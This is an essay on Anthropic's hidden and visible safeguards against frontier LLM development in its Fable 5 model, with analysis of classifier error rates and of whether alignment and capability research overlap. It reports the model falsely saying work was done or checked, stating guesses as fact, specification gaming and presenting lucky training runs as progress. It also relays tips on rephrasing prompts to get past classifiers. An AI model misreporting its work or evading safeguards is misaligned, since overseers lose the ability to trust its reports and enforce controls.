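### The open safeguards, and what Anthropic left out

Anthropic handled cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation quite differently, by openly passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier LLM development, first version |
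|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, made less effective |
| What the user sees | A notice | Nothing |
| Quality of the answer | That of a model the user can test separately | Unknown |
| If the flag is a mistake | The user can complain or rephrase | The user does not find out |

Anthropic also measured some effects of the open safeguards. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose 89 programming tasks are more ordinary, they interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Fable 5 scored 84.3% there, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 on its own.

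Anthropic published no such comparison for the hidden limit. Mowshowitz thought the hidden version was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged purely by the model's outputs. He may be right, since a slightly weakened Fable 5 could still be better than Opus 4.8 at distributed training. But Anthropic never said how much weaker the answers became.

Anthropic also did not disclose which of the methods were active, how confident the software had to be before it intervened, or how often it flagged harmless work. In the ClaudeDevs announcement, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic claimed that invisible safeguards had allowed it to launch with "very few false positives", but gave no number. It is also unclear exactly when the hidden limit ended. Anthropic announced on the night of 10 June that visible fallbacks would start "this week", so Fable 5 may have kept silently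 weakening some answers after the apology.

### What else the card said about the first version

Anthropic also counted the limit as protection for its rivals. In section 2.4.3.1 of the card, it considers the risk that Claude, if used by another well-resourced AI developer, might undermine that developer's research. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had found no sign that Mythos 5 consistently pursued goals of that kind. It also listed "limited deployments" as a moderate mitigating factor, since Claude cannot sabotage a laboratory that does not use it. Anthropic's terms forbid other frontier developers to use Claude for this work, and the new safeguards "reduce the incentive" to use Fable 5 for it.

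Under the first version, only laboratories that had read page 13 had this incentive to go elsewhere, and the rest would have carried on with a weakened model. Mowshowitz noted a tension between this section and the new restrictions. Anthropic considered it a risk that Claude might covertly damage another developer's research, yet arranged for Claude to covertly give such developers worse help. Withholding good advice is milder than sabotage, and here the company would be making the decision, not the model, but the developer would have had trouble telling the difference.

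The original section had a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the first safeguards. Anthropic deleted it on 11 June as "no longer relevant", and the changelog gives only its subject. It would have been useful to know whether Fable 5 still behaved honestly in tests while the safeguards were limiting it.

Section 7.6, part of Anthropic's assessment of model welfare, contains the best published evidence of what the interventions did to the model. Anthropic carries out these assessments because it thinks its models might have experiences that matter morally. Early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", a problem it had documented in Mythos Preview, in which a model works out one answer but keeps writing another. This suggests that at least some prototypes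 interfered with the model's ability to finish a line of thought, rather than only making it leave out details.

Anthropic then monitored the model for apparent distress, using both its text and probes of its internal activity. It reported that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version of the limit than without it. Anthropic gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how small an increase the tests would have detected.

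The company also showed Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them, in case the limit went against their preferences. Mythos 5 raised various concerns. Anthropic says that it had resolved the central ones by the launch, and that Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns about it. Section 7.6 does not specify these concerns, but an account of the interviews elsewhere in the card mentions one.

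In *Fable and Mythos*, Mowshowitz did not believe the finding about distress. He thought such modifications would obviously distress Claude, and argued that a test that missed this cast doubt on Anthropic's other welfare results. He also pointed out that Mythos 5 had raised this concern in the interviews, where it worried about what changes made while it was running meant for its welfare and asked Anthropic to apply its welfare process to them. The request is good evidence of the model's stated preferences, but it does not prove that the launched version caused distress. Mythos 5 repeatedly urged Anthropic not to take its reports about itself at face value.

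### What 0.03% of traffic means

The limit could affect nearly a third of a laboratory's requests, even though Anthropic estimates that it affects only 0.03% of all traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That estimate comes to 300 requests in a million. If all 300 came from 0.1% of organisations, and these were of average size, they would send 1,000 of the million requests, and the limit would weaken Fable 5 on 30% of their requests.

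The true share could be much lower or higher. Organisations that train language models probably use Claude more than most. If they send ten times as many requests as the average organisation, the limit affects only 3% of their requests. If they are of average size but make up 0.05% of organisations instead of 0.1%, the share rises to 60%. Some affected requests may also have come from other organisations, since "concentrated" does not mean "all".

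Anthropic did not define "traffic" either. It may have counted requests, conversations or the amount of text, and a single programming session can include hundreds of requests. The 0.03% is therefore hard to compare with the figure for the open safeguards, which Anthropic gave as a share of sessions (under 5%).

The estimate also doesn't show how often the software was wrong. Suppose 200 requests in a million are for frontier LLM development, and the software catches 180 of them but also flags 120 harmless requests. The total is 300, as Anthropic estimated, but 40% of the flags are mistakes.

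Software that made this many mistakes would still have been accurate in another sense, because it would have wrongly flagged only about one in 8,300 harmless requests. Real targets are so rare that even a tiny error rate among harmless requests produces many false positives relative to correct flags. The 300 flags could also have been 290 correct ones and 10 mistakes, an error share of about 3%. Anthropic could reasonably have described either result as "very few false positives".

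### Which research was the target?

The card's three examples (pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design) are all parts of building large models. A pretraining pipeline includes the software that gathers and cleans the text the model learns from.

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez another example, the optimisation of chips developed by foreign adversaries. The current scope reflects this, as Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that makes a chip perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as possible. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but the list may not be complete.

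On 9 June, Anthropic wrote that the interventions would not affect "the vast majority of coding work". This did little to reassure AI researchers. Most coding has nothing to do with AI, so the statement could have been true even if the limit had covered their entire field. Within two days, Anthropic wrote in the revised card that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of "AI development or research". By that description, someone who trains a neural network to forecast electricity demand, or builds an app on top of a chatbot, is well outside the target.

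Several kinds of research are harder to place:

- **Post-training** is the training a language model receives after pretraining, for example to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. Anthropic did not name it, but post-training a large model requires much of the same distributed infrastructure.
- **Interpretability** researchers usually study finished models, so they have no need for a pretraining pipeline. But if the model is large, they may need code that runs it on many chips and records its activations, and that code can resemble training infrastructure.
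- **Safety pretraining** changes the pretraining data to make the finished model safer, for instance by removing instructions for making weapons. Its purpose is protective, but the researcher has to build or modify a pretraining pipeline, which was the first of Anthropic's examples.
- **Open reinforcement learning tools** are freely available programs for training models by trial and reward. The same program may train a small model on one computer or a very large one on thousands of chips, and a request to fix a bug in it need not reveal which.

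Safety pretraining fits the wording best, and a classifier that went by the task could reasonably have flagged it. For the other three, much would depend on scale. A student who post-trains a small model on a single chip is hardly doing frontier development. But the card gives no threshold for model size, number of chips or computing power, so researchers could not check whether their work counted as frontier development.

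### Fear of being blocked, and actual blocks

Users could not document a case of the hidden limit at work, because a poor answer might have come from the limit or from an ordinary mistake by the model. The critics therefore described mostly suspicions on 9 and 10 June. In his launch-day essay for Interconnects, Lambert wrote that he could not trust Fable 5 in his "professional domains building models", but he did not report a bad answer. Some safety researchers avoided using the model because they could not tell whether the limit applied to their projects.

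According to Mowshowitz, many people on X confidently claimed that the true rate must have been much higher than 0.03%, though they had no way to measure it. But he thought that users' worry about the limit did more damage than the limit itself. In his hypothetical comparison, users worry about 3% of their requests while the limit affects 0.03%, so they worry about 100 requests for every one affected. He would have preferred a visible fallback, even if it caught ten times as many requests.

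Once the flags were visible, users could report them. One user asked Fable 5 to check, and if possible fix, some potentially incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning preprint, but Opus 4.8 answered instead. The user thought the work was high quality and would have missed the switch without the notice. Opus 4.8 is not the same as a weakened Fable 5, but the case shows that someone doing serious technical work can miss a drop to a weaker model.

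A reader gave another example in the comments on Lambert's follow-up essay, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. The reader had asked Fable 5 why so little work had followed up on a niche 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to divide a long task into smaller ones. The question was flagged, though an answer seems unlikely to have helped anyone build a frontier model. However, neither user said which category the flag belonged to, so another classifier may have been responsible.

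Some comments that look like reports of blocks describe people avoiding Fable 5. Another of Lambert's readers, who works on language models of genomes, wrote that they wouldn't try to talk to it. The biology classifier was probably the bigger obstacle for that researcher. Lambert was less worried than before, because he could now try Fable 5 in his own work and find out whether it was restricted.

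Weak evidence suggests that the classifiers also reached interpretability research. Mowshowitz quoted a user who said Fable 5 would help with interpretability research as long as the prompts kept mentioning safety and never included the word "improve". Mowshowitz presumed that such posts were mostly jokes or wild guesses.

Classifiers in the other categories made obvious mistakes too. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on 10 June but got a normal answer when Understanding AI tried it again soon afterwards. A programmer received a cybersecurity flag after asking for help with a tool for sorting software bugs, then got the help from Fable 5 in a new conversation. Mowshowitz found that he could not ask Fable 5 about its own system card, possibly because the card is full of material on weapons and hacking. According to Anthropic's current help page, the checks cover everything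 the model reads, including files and search results, so a document's contents can trigger a fallback even when the question about it is harmless.

These reports are weak evidence of how accurate the hidden limit was. ClaudeDevs had warned that visible safeguards would produce more false positives, because users can learn from the notices how to get around the safeguards, and Anthropic has to flag more requests to compensate. The hidden limit might not have flagged the question about the 2012 paper.

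The problem has not gone away entirely. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, lists a category named "frontier_llm" for requests that could help develop competing AI models, and states that "benign machine learning work" can also trigger it. In September 2026, Anthropic counted this category among those with the fewest false positives, but it did not publish the rates. To discourage large-scale testing of the safeguards, it charges API customers for these refusals even if the model has produced no output. A researcher whose harmless request triggers the classifier may therefore pay for the refusal and again for the fallback model's answer.

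## Can capability research be separated from alignment research?

Will Brown wrote that capability and alignment research are coupled, but he did not explain what couples them. His claim could mean any of three things:

- Shared tools: alignment researchers need the same software and training runs as capability researchers.
- Spillover: the results of alignment research also make models more capable.
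- Detection: no classifier can tell from a request which kind of research it serves.

Alignment and capability research could overlap in their tools, their results or their requests to Claude, and any one of these overlaps could exist without the other two. A laboratory that removes all text about pathogens from its pretraining data needs a pretraining pipeline, but the resulting model knows less, and the filtering code shows the purpose. A researcher who only writes prompts for finished models might find a way to make them follow instructions better, which would be a capability gain without any training run. Two projects with quite different tools and results may still send Claude the same request to find a memory leak in a Python script.

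Brown's complaint depends on alignment and capability researchers using the same tools. If alignment researchers never built pretraining pipelines, Anthropic could refuse to help with them without harming alignment research. Alignment requests must also be hard to identify, at least in practice, because otherwise Anthropic could let them through. Spillover would weaken his case, because if alignment results speed up capability research, a company that wants to slow its rivals has a reason to restrict alignment research too.

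### Safety questions that require a training run

Developers usually make a model safe after pretraining, by training it to refuse harmful requests. If they publish the weights, anyone can undo this with further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that existing safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen updates to the weights during hostile fine-tuning. They asked whether a model would resist such fine-tuning for longer if text about dangerous biology were left out of its pretraining data.

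The researchers had to pretrain several models from scratch because studying a finished model could not answer their question. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some with the dangerous text and some without. Their software searched every document for terms on a blocklist and sent any document with at least two of them to a small classifier, which determined whether to drop it. About 92% of the pretraining documents never reached the classifier, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version dropped every document the blocklist search flagged.

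The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They did no worse on unrelated subjects. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and no defence in the study survived an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Yarin Gal, who supervised Kirsch's doctorate, is a co-author.

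In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied the behaviour, rather than the knowledge, of smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, whatever their pretraining data. Differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned them on unrelated school mathematics problems. The conventionally pretrained model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The model pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%, apparently because it had never learned how to handle harmful material. Adding rewritten versions of harmful texts, examples of refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data reduced the figure to 20%.

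The researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining, which lowered the figure to about 8%. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the figure stayed at about 30%. This comparison is the study's best evidence that safety researchers need access to pretraining.

In a third study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models misbehave partly because their training data contains so much text about AI misbehaving. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text, one on text with most mentions of AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option,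 such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The effect persisted after further training. After all four models received the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. These are multiple-choice answers from small models, so they may be a poor guide to how a large model acts when it has real tools.

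Each full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or more than ten days on a cluster of 80. Work like this therefore involves pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure, two of Anthropic's three examples of frontier LLM development, though its scale may fall well short of the frontier.

The three studies show that some safety questions require pretraining, but not that most do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, notes that safety training and data curation need a lot of computing power, large datasets and access to training pipelines, while prompting and filtering a model's inputs and outputs need no training.

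Even researchers who study pretraining can often avoid doing all of it. Tice and colleagues used a model published by O'Brien and colleagues as their ordinary model, and added only the last stage of training. They also got most of the benefit by adding the documents about well-behaved AI during midtraining, the final tenth of the base model's training. A team with a suitable open-weight model could therefore skip the most expensive part. But it would still have to train on about 50 billion tokens, using much the same software, and someone else would have to have pretrained and released the model.

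### Does alignment research make models more capable?

The best-known example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model is trained to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it became a standard way of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter model.

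It hardly matters to a customer whether the training made the smaller model more capable or, as one can argue, only drew out abilities it already had. A rival that wants to sell an assistant needs this kind of alignment as much as it needs pretraining.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied the relationship more broadly in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, because many safety tests reward a more capable model. They used principal component analysis to combine each of 26 chat models' results on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, chosen to best capture the differences between the models. This score explained about 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test, from 100%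 for identical rankings to −100% for reversed ones. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
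| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked the models' general capability. ETHICS and MT-Bench scores correlated with capability at least as strongly as the capability benchmarks did with one another, which was 67.5% on average. But more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to answer more questions about weapons correctly, so improving general capability did not solve those problems.

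The choice of measurement can create much of the apparent link. Suppose a model says it is 70% sure of its answers and is right 70% of the time, while a stronger model says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds together two parts:

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

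Here *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is the share of correct answers. The first part is zero for both models, but the second is 0.21 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger. The stronger model appears better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that leaves out the second part had a correlation of only 20.1%.

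This study compares finished models and finds that the more capable ones do better on certain safety tests. It offers weak support for spillover because it does not test how alignment research changes a model. The same result could occur even if no alignment technique had ever improved capabilities. Ren and colleagues themselves wanted researchers to focus on safety goals that can be separated from general capability, which assumes that such goals exist.

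The newer pretraining studies give more direct evidence because they change the safety measure and then test the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues and Maini and colleagues found no general loss on standard benchmarks. Tice and colleagues found a loss of at most four percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks. All three groups made models safer without making them noticeably more capable. Spillover therefore seems to come from some alignment methods, especially those that teach a model to give people what they ask for, rather than from alignment research in general.

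The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers kept capability and alignment work partly separate. They trained one copy of a pretrained model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on data about the principles the model should follow, then trained a single model to learn from both. But they had already filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, so some of the safety work was part of the same pipeline that produced the model's capabilities.

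### What can a classifier tell from a request?

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expresses doubt that there is a clear border between frontier LLM development and alignment research, and adds that a classifier would make mistakes even if there were one.

In section 6.3.4 of the system card, Anthropic describes one test that seems relevant to this question. It measured how often its models refused single requests for help with code for AI safety research, each with a clear safety application. Mythos 5 refused less often than any other model Anthropic had tested. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than all the older models.

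The test mainly measured the model itself. Mythos 5 ran without Fable 5's extra safeguards, so its low score reflects only how readily the model itself helps. The two have the same weights, so Fable 5's classifiers may explain the small gap between their scores. But the test could not have detected the hidden limit on frontier LLM development, because it counted refusals, and a deliberately weakened answer would count as help.

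Counting refusals could detect the visible fallback, but the changelog includes no repeat of the test after Anthropic introduced the fallback. The requests were also easy cases, because each had an obvious safety purpose. A researcher who asks for help with a crashing training run usually has no reason to mention what the run is for.

A more informative test would use pairs of requests for nearly the same code. CoLoR-Filter, which Kirsch helped develop, selects pretraining data that should make a model better at chosen tasks. O'Brien and colleagues selected data to make a model worse at a chosen task. Someone could ask Fable 5 to write the software for each kind of filter, then compare how often the classifier flags the requests and how good the answers are. Running the same pairs on Mythos 5 would show how much of any difference came from the safeguards.

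In June 2026, an anonymous tester did something similar for other subjects in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions, using the same software for both. Opus 4.8 answered every question, but Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 virology questions. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

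The sample was small and contained no questions about machine learning, so it does not show how the classifier for frontier LLM development performed. It does suggest at least one of Fable 5's classifiers relied on subject matter far more than on danger. That approach is crude in biology, but it would be useless for separating alignment from capability research, because both involve training and studying the same models.

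Anthropic can improve its classifiers. In an August 2026 post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, it explained that a classifier has to learn which requests the company considers in scope, and that reducing both false alarms and missed cases takes repeated tuning. Anthropic had started with a very broad biology classifier to release the model sooner.

More tuning will not help if the request contains no sign of its purpose. A classifier could consider users' stated purposes, but a capability researcher can easily claim to be working on safety. If the classifier ignores such claims, it cannot distinguish a safety researcher who builds a pretraining pipeline from anyone else who builds one. The switch to a visible safeguard made the problem harder, because users who can see the flags can try different descriptions.

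Anthropic could avoid much of the problem by checking who is asking. It already planned to do this in biology, where vetted users with beneficial projects would get access to Mythos 5's abilities. A similar arrangement for alignment researchers would not require a classifier to infer anyone's purpose. But Anthropic would have to decide who counts as an alignment researcher, and a company like Brown's, which trains general-purpose open models, might well not qualify.

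### The case for a narrow block

Much research is still clearly either capability or alignment work. An engineer who designs a faster chip for training is doing capability work, even if a safety team later uses the chip. A researcher who tests whether a finished model deceives its users is doing alignment work and does not need a pretraining pipeline. Other projects are harder to classify, so some mistakes are likely.

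Even the pretraining studies included plenty of work that would be unaffected if Anthropic blocked only help with the pipeline and the distributed training software. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write their test scenarios. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their finished models by fine-tuning them for about 17 hours on two chips, which is too small a scale to count as frontier development. Under such a block, the same researchers could still use Anthropic's best model to design experiments, write tests and analyse results.

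A block also would not have made the rest of the researchers' work impossible. They completed all three studies before Fable 5 existed, and a team today can still get help from Opus 4.8 under the visible fallback. Alignment research therefore loses whatever extra help Fable 5 would have given over Opus 4.8 on the affected tasks. That loss may be modest now, but it will grow if Anthropic keeps restricting its newest models and their lead over the fallback model increases.

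Releasing open-weight models can also help people with harmful aims, as O'Brien and colleagues accept, though they support research on such models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use. Someone who publishes a powerful model along with the safety research done on it also gives the model to people with harmful aims. Anthropic could use Brown's premise to defend a restriction, because if capability and alignment work are inseparable, Claude cannot help with one without helping with the other.

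That argument is strongest for models near the frontier and much weaker for the models in these studies. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their baseline reached 50% on a public biology test and used the rest of their computing power for filtering experiments, rather than trying to match the best models of similar size. Publishing such models adds little to what a malicious user could already download. The filtering method also addresses the danger that critics of open release worry about, and a company that keeps its weights private has less need to develop it.

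On balance, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Brown's. Some alignment research needs the same tools as capability research, and in those cases a classifier will have trouble telling the two apart. Much alignment research doesn't need those tools, and the results of alignment research often add nothing to a model's general capability. "Overlapping" would be more accurate than "coupled". The overlap supports the complaint that Anthropic's restriction would catch some alignment research, but not the claim that it would catch most of it.

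### What did Anthropic's policy assume?

Anthropic tried to separate frontier LLM development from other work on AI, rather than capability research from alignment research. Inventing a better way to recognise tumours in scans is capability research, but it falls outside the restriction. The restriction probably does cover alignment research that involves pretraining a very large language model on filtered data to make it safer. The system card's passage on the safeguards contains no exception for alignment.

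In the revised card, Anthropic said its classifiers would not affect most AI research. That is possible only if the restricted tasks can be separated from most other research, including most alignment research. If Anthropic expected this, it cannot have believed that capability and alignment research are inseparable.

The refusal test supports the same conclusion. Anthropic thought its models should help with legitimate safety research, and it treated a low refusal rate as a good result. To write the test, it had to collect requests it could recognise as safety research.

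Anthropic restricted certain tasks whatever their purpose, on the assumption that few alignment researchers would need help with them. The policy therefore does not treat capability and alignment research as inseparable. Critics can reasonably dispute Anthropic's assumption, partly because Anthropic acknowledged in the same section of the revised card that it had prioritized its classifiers' robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and that it still had to improve their precision.

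Anthropic originally estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but this does not show how much it would affect alignment researchers, who are a tiny fraction of Claude's users. If they sent 0.01% of all requests, the limit could have weakened every answer they received and still stayed within the estimate.

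## Why did Anthropic restrict this work, and how strong are its reasons?

Anthropic presented the limit on frontier LLM development as a safety measure. In the original passage, it gave three reasons: it did not want to speed up developers who take fewer precautions, recent models could accelerate their own development, and a contract does not stop the people most willing to break it. None of these explains why Anthropic hid the limit. On the night it abandoned the secrecy, Anthropic said it had hidden the limit because users might probe a visible safeguard.

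### Would Claude help less careful developers?

The first reason goes back to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February. In section 6.1, Anthropic considers how it might add to global risk even if its own models were safe. By building powerful models, it may help other companies build them sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It lists three ways this could happen:

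- Others could train their models on Claude's answers.
- They could obtain Anthropic's secrets through leaks, or work out its methods by studying its models.
- Anthropic's commercial success could attract more investment to the industry, and its demand for computing power could increase the supply.

This list does not include customers asking Claude to write a training pipeline, although the June safeguard was meant to catch such requests. The worry extends to this case because Claude would be helping the other developer directly.

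A bigger problem for the argument is that Anthropic wrote in February that it "isn't obvious" that faster AI development is bad. Faster progress leaves less time to study models capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to regulate. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It also makes people more likely to build advanced AI with today's training methods, which Anthropic considers relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware is so plentiful that progress could become even faster.

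The case for the restriction therefore depends on the narrower claim that it is bad to speed up developers whose safeguards are worse than Anthropic's. That claim is plausible, but the classifier detects certain kinds of work regardless of the customer's precautions, so a laboratory with excellent safeguards gets the same treatment as one with none.

Anthropic's case also assumes that it can tell which developers are careful enough, but it had missed a large gap in its own defences. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that its classifiers against biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Other developers may well have done worse.

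After the protest, Anthropic put more emphasis on foreign adversaries. It did not want them to use Claude to erode America's advantage, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. This is a clearer reason than the general worry about pace, and it fits the point about democracies in the Risk Report. The obvious objection is that it justifies restricting adversaries, not every customer. Anthropic could reply that an adversary can download an open-weight model as soon as a friendly start-up publishes it, but that reply is fair only for models near the frontier.

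### How much do these models speed up AI research?

Withholding Claude would protect nobody if it were of little use for building AI. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's original passage in full, including a reference to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic dropped these words when it revised the card on 11 June, and the changelog does not explain why.

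Yet Anthropic also wrote in the card that the model "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers". Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic apparently considered the model too useful for rivals to have, even though it fell below the company's own danger threshold for automated research.

Both statements can be true because the threshold is very high. A model reaches it only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which Anthropic judges by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. A model that meets neither condition could still help a rival a lot.

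Anthropic's evidence that the model cannot replace its staff comes from a review of 886 uses of a nearly final version in ordinary internal work. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not. In one case, it was monitoring a software release and told the engineer that there was no sign of errors. It had searched for one type of error while 77,000 of another type accumulated.

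The model does much better on narrow engineering tasks with a clear measure of success. In a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of 69.6 times, compared with 32.6 times for Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to get above 4 times. In another test, Mythos 5 made a kernel run 431 times faster; a speed-up of 300 times corresponds to about 40 hours of human work. These tasks resemble the work Anthropic restricted, so Fable 5 could be very useful to an engineer who builds training systems, even if it is a poor substitute for one.

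The comparison with Opus 4.8 also gives a rough idea of how much a user loses with the visible fallback. It probably overstates the loss, because Opus 4.8 usually rated its result good enough and stopped after one further round of improvements. A persistent user could get it to keep improving the result.

Anthropic has weaker evidence about the overall pace of its research. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score, on which Mythos 5 reached 161.3 and the earlier Mythos Preview 158.9. Both scores are above the trend of older models by about the same distance, which Anthropic takes as a sign that progress is not accelerating further. But their 95% ranges, 157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8, mostly overlap, so a modest acceleration could easily go undetected.

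Anthropic also measures internally how much AI speeds up its work, but it did not publish those measurements in the card. It described the speedup as meaningful but well short of a doubling, and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. In August, Anthropic still said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

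This fits poorly with Anthropic's claim in early June, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, that humans now made only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions" in its research. If so, Claude was already supplying a good deal of judgment. The two accounts are compatible only if the few decisions left to humans matter far more than the rest.

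METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 before its release. In an excerpt that Anthropic printed in the card, METR judged the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. That review covered Opus 4.6 and older models, and its finding is not evidence that the risk was high.

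The most useful outside estimate came later, from the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Opus 4.6 is not the model that answers flagged requests. But it scored 30.8 on Anthropic's training test, close to Opus 4.8's 32.6, so the study may give a fair idea of what the fallback costs on tasks like this one. It would be a mistake to apply the figure to a whole research programme. If engineering takes up a share *f* of a project and a model makes that part *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

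1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

With *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 1.8, the project goes about 1.29 times as fast, so a year of work takes a little over nine months. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. These inputs are illustrative, and a laboratory that has to wait for chips would gain less. But they show how a model can help greatly with the restricted tasks while Anthropic's overall progress speeds up by much less than a factor of two.

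Another outside test supports the same conclusion. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Fable 5 led both at speeding up the training of a small image classifier and at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

Fable 5 did far worse when it had to come up with a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human technique, new to both models, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

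Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and then presented a lucky result as progress. Even when the researchers gave it the human-written paper, it did not match the paper's result.

Fable 5's safeguards could have lowered its score, since post-training a language model is close to the restricted work. Owen and Bye neither mention interference nor rule it out. After June, a flagged request would have led to a refusal or a visible change of model, so the researchers would probably have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had none of Anthropic's safeguards, also fell far short. It is more likely that both models were bad at this kind of research.

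So Anthropic's premise is true of engineering but doubtful for new ideas. Fable 5 could help a competent team build a training system faster, but it could not supply research insight the team lacked. That supports restricting a few engineering tasks, which is roughly what Anthropic chose to do.

### Who gains from the restriction?

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while denying it to others. According to Goldman, Howard called this "the opposite of the safe path" because the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

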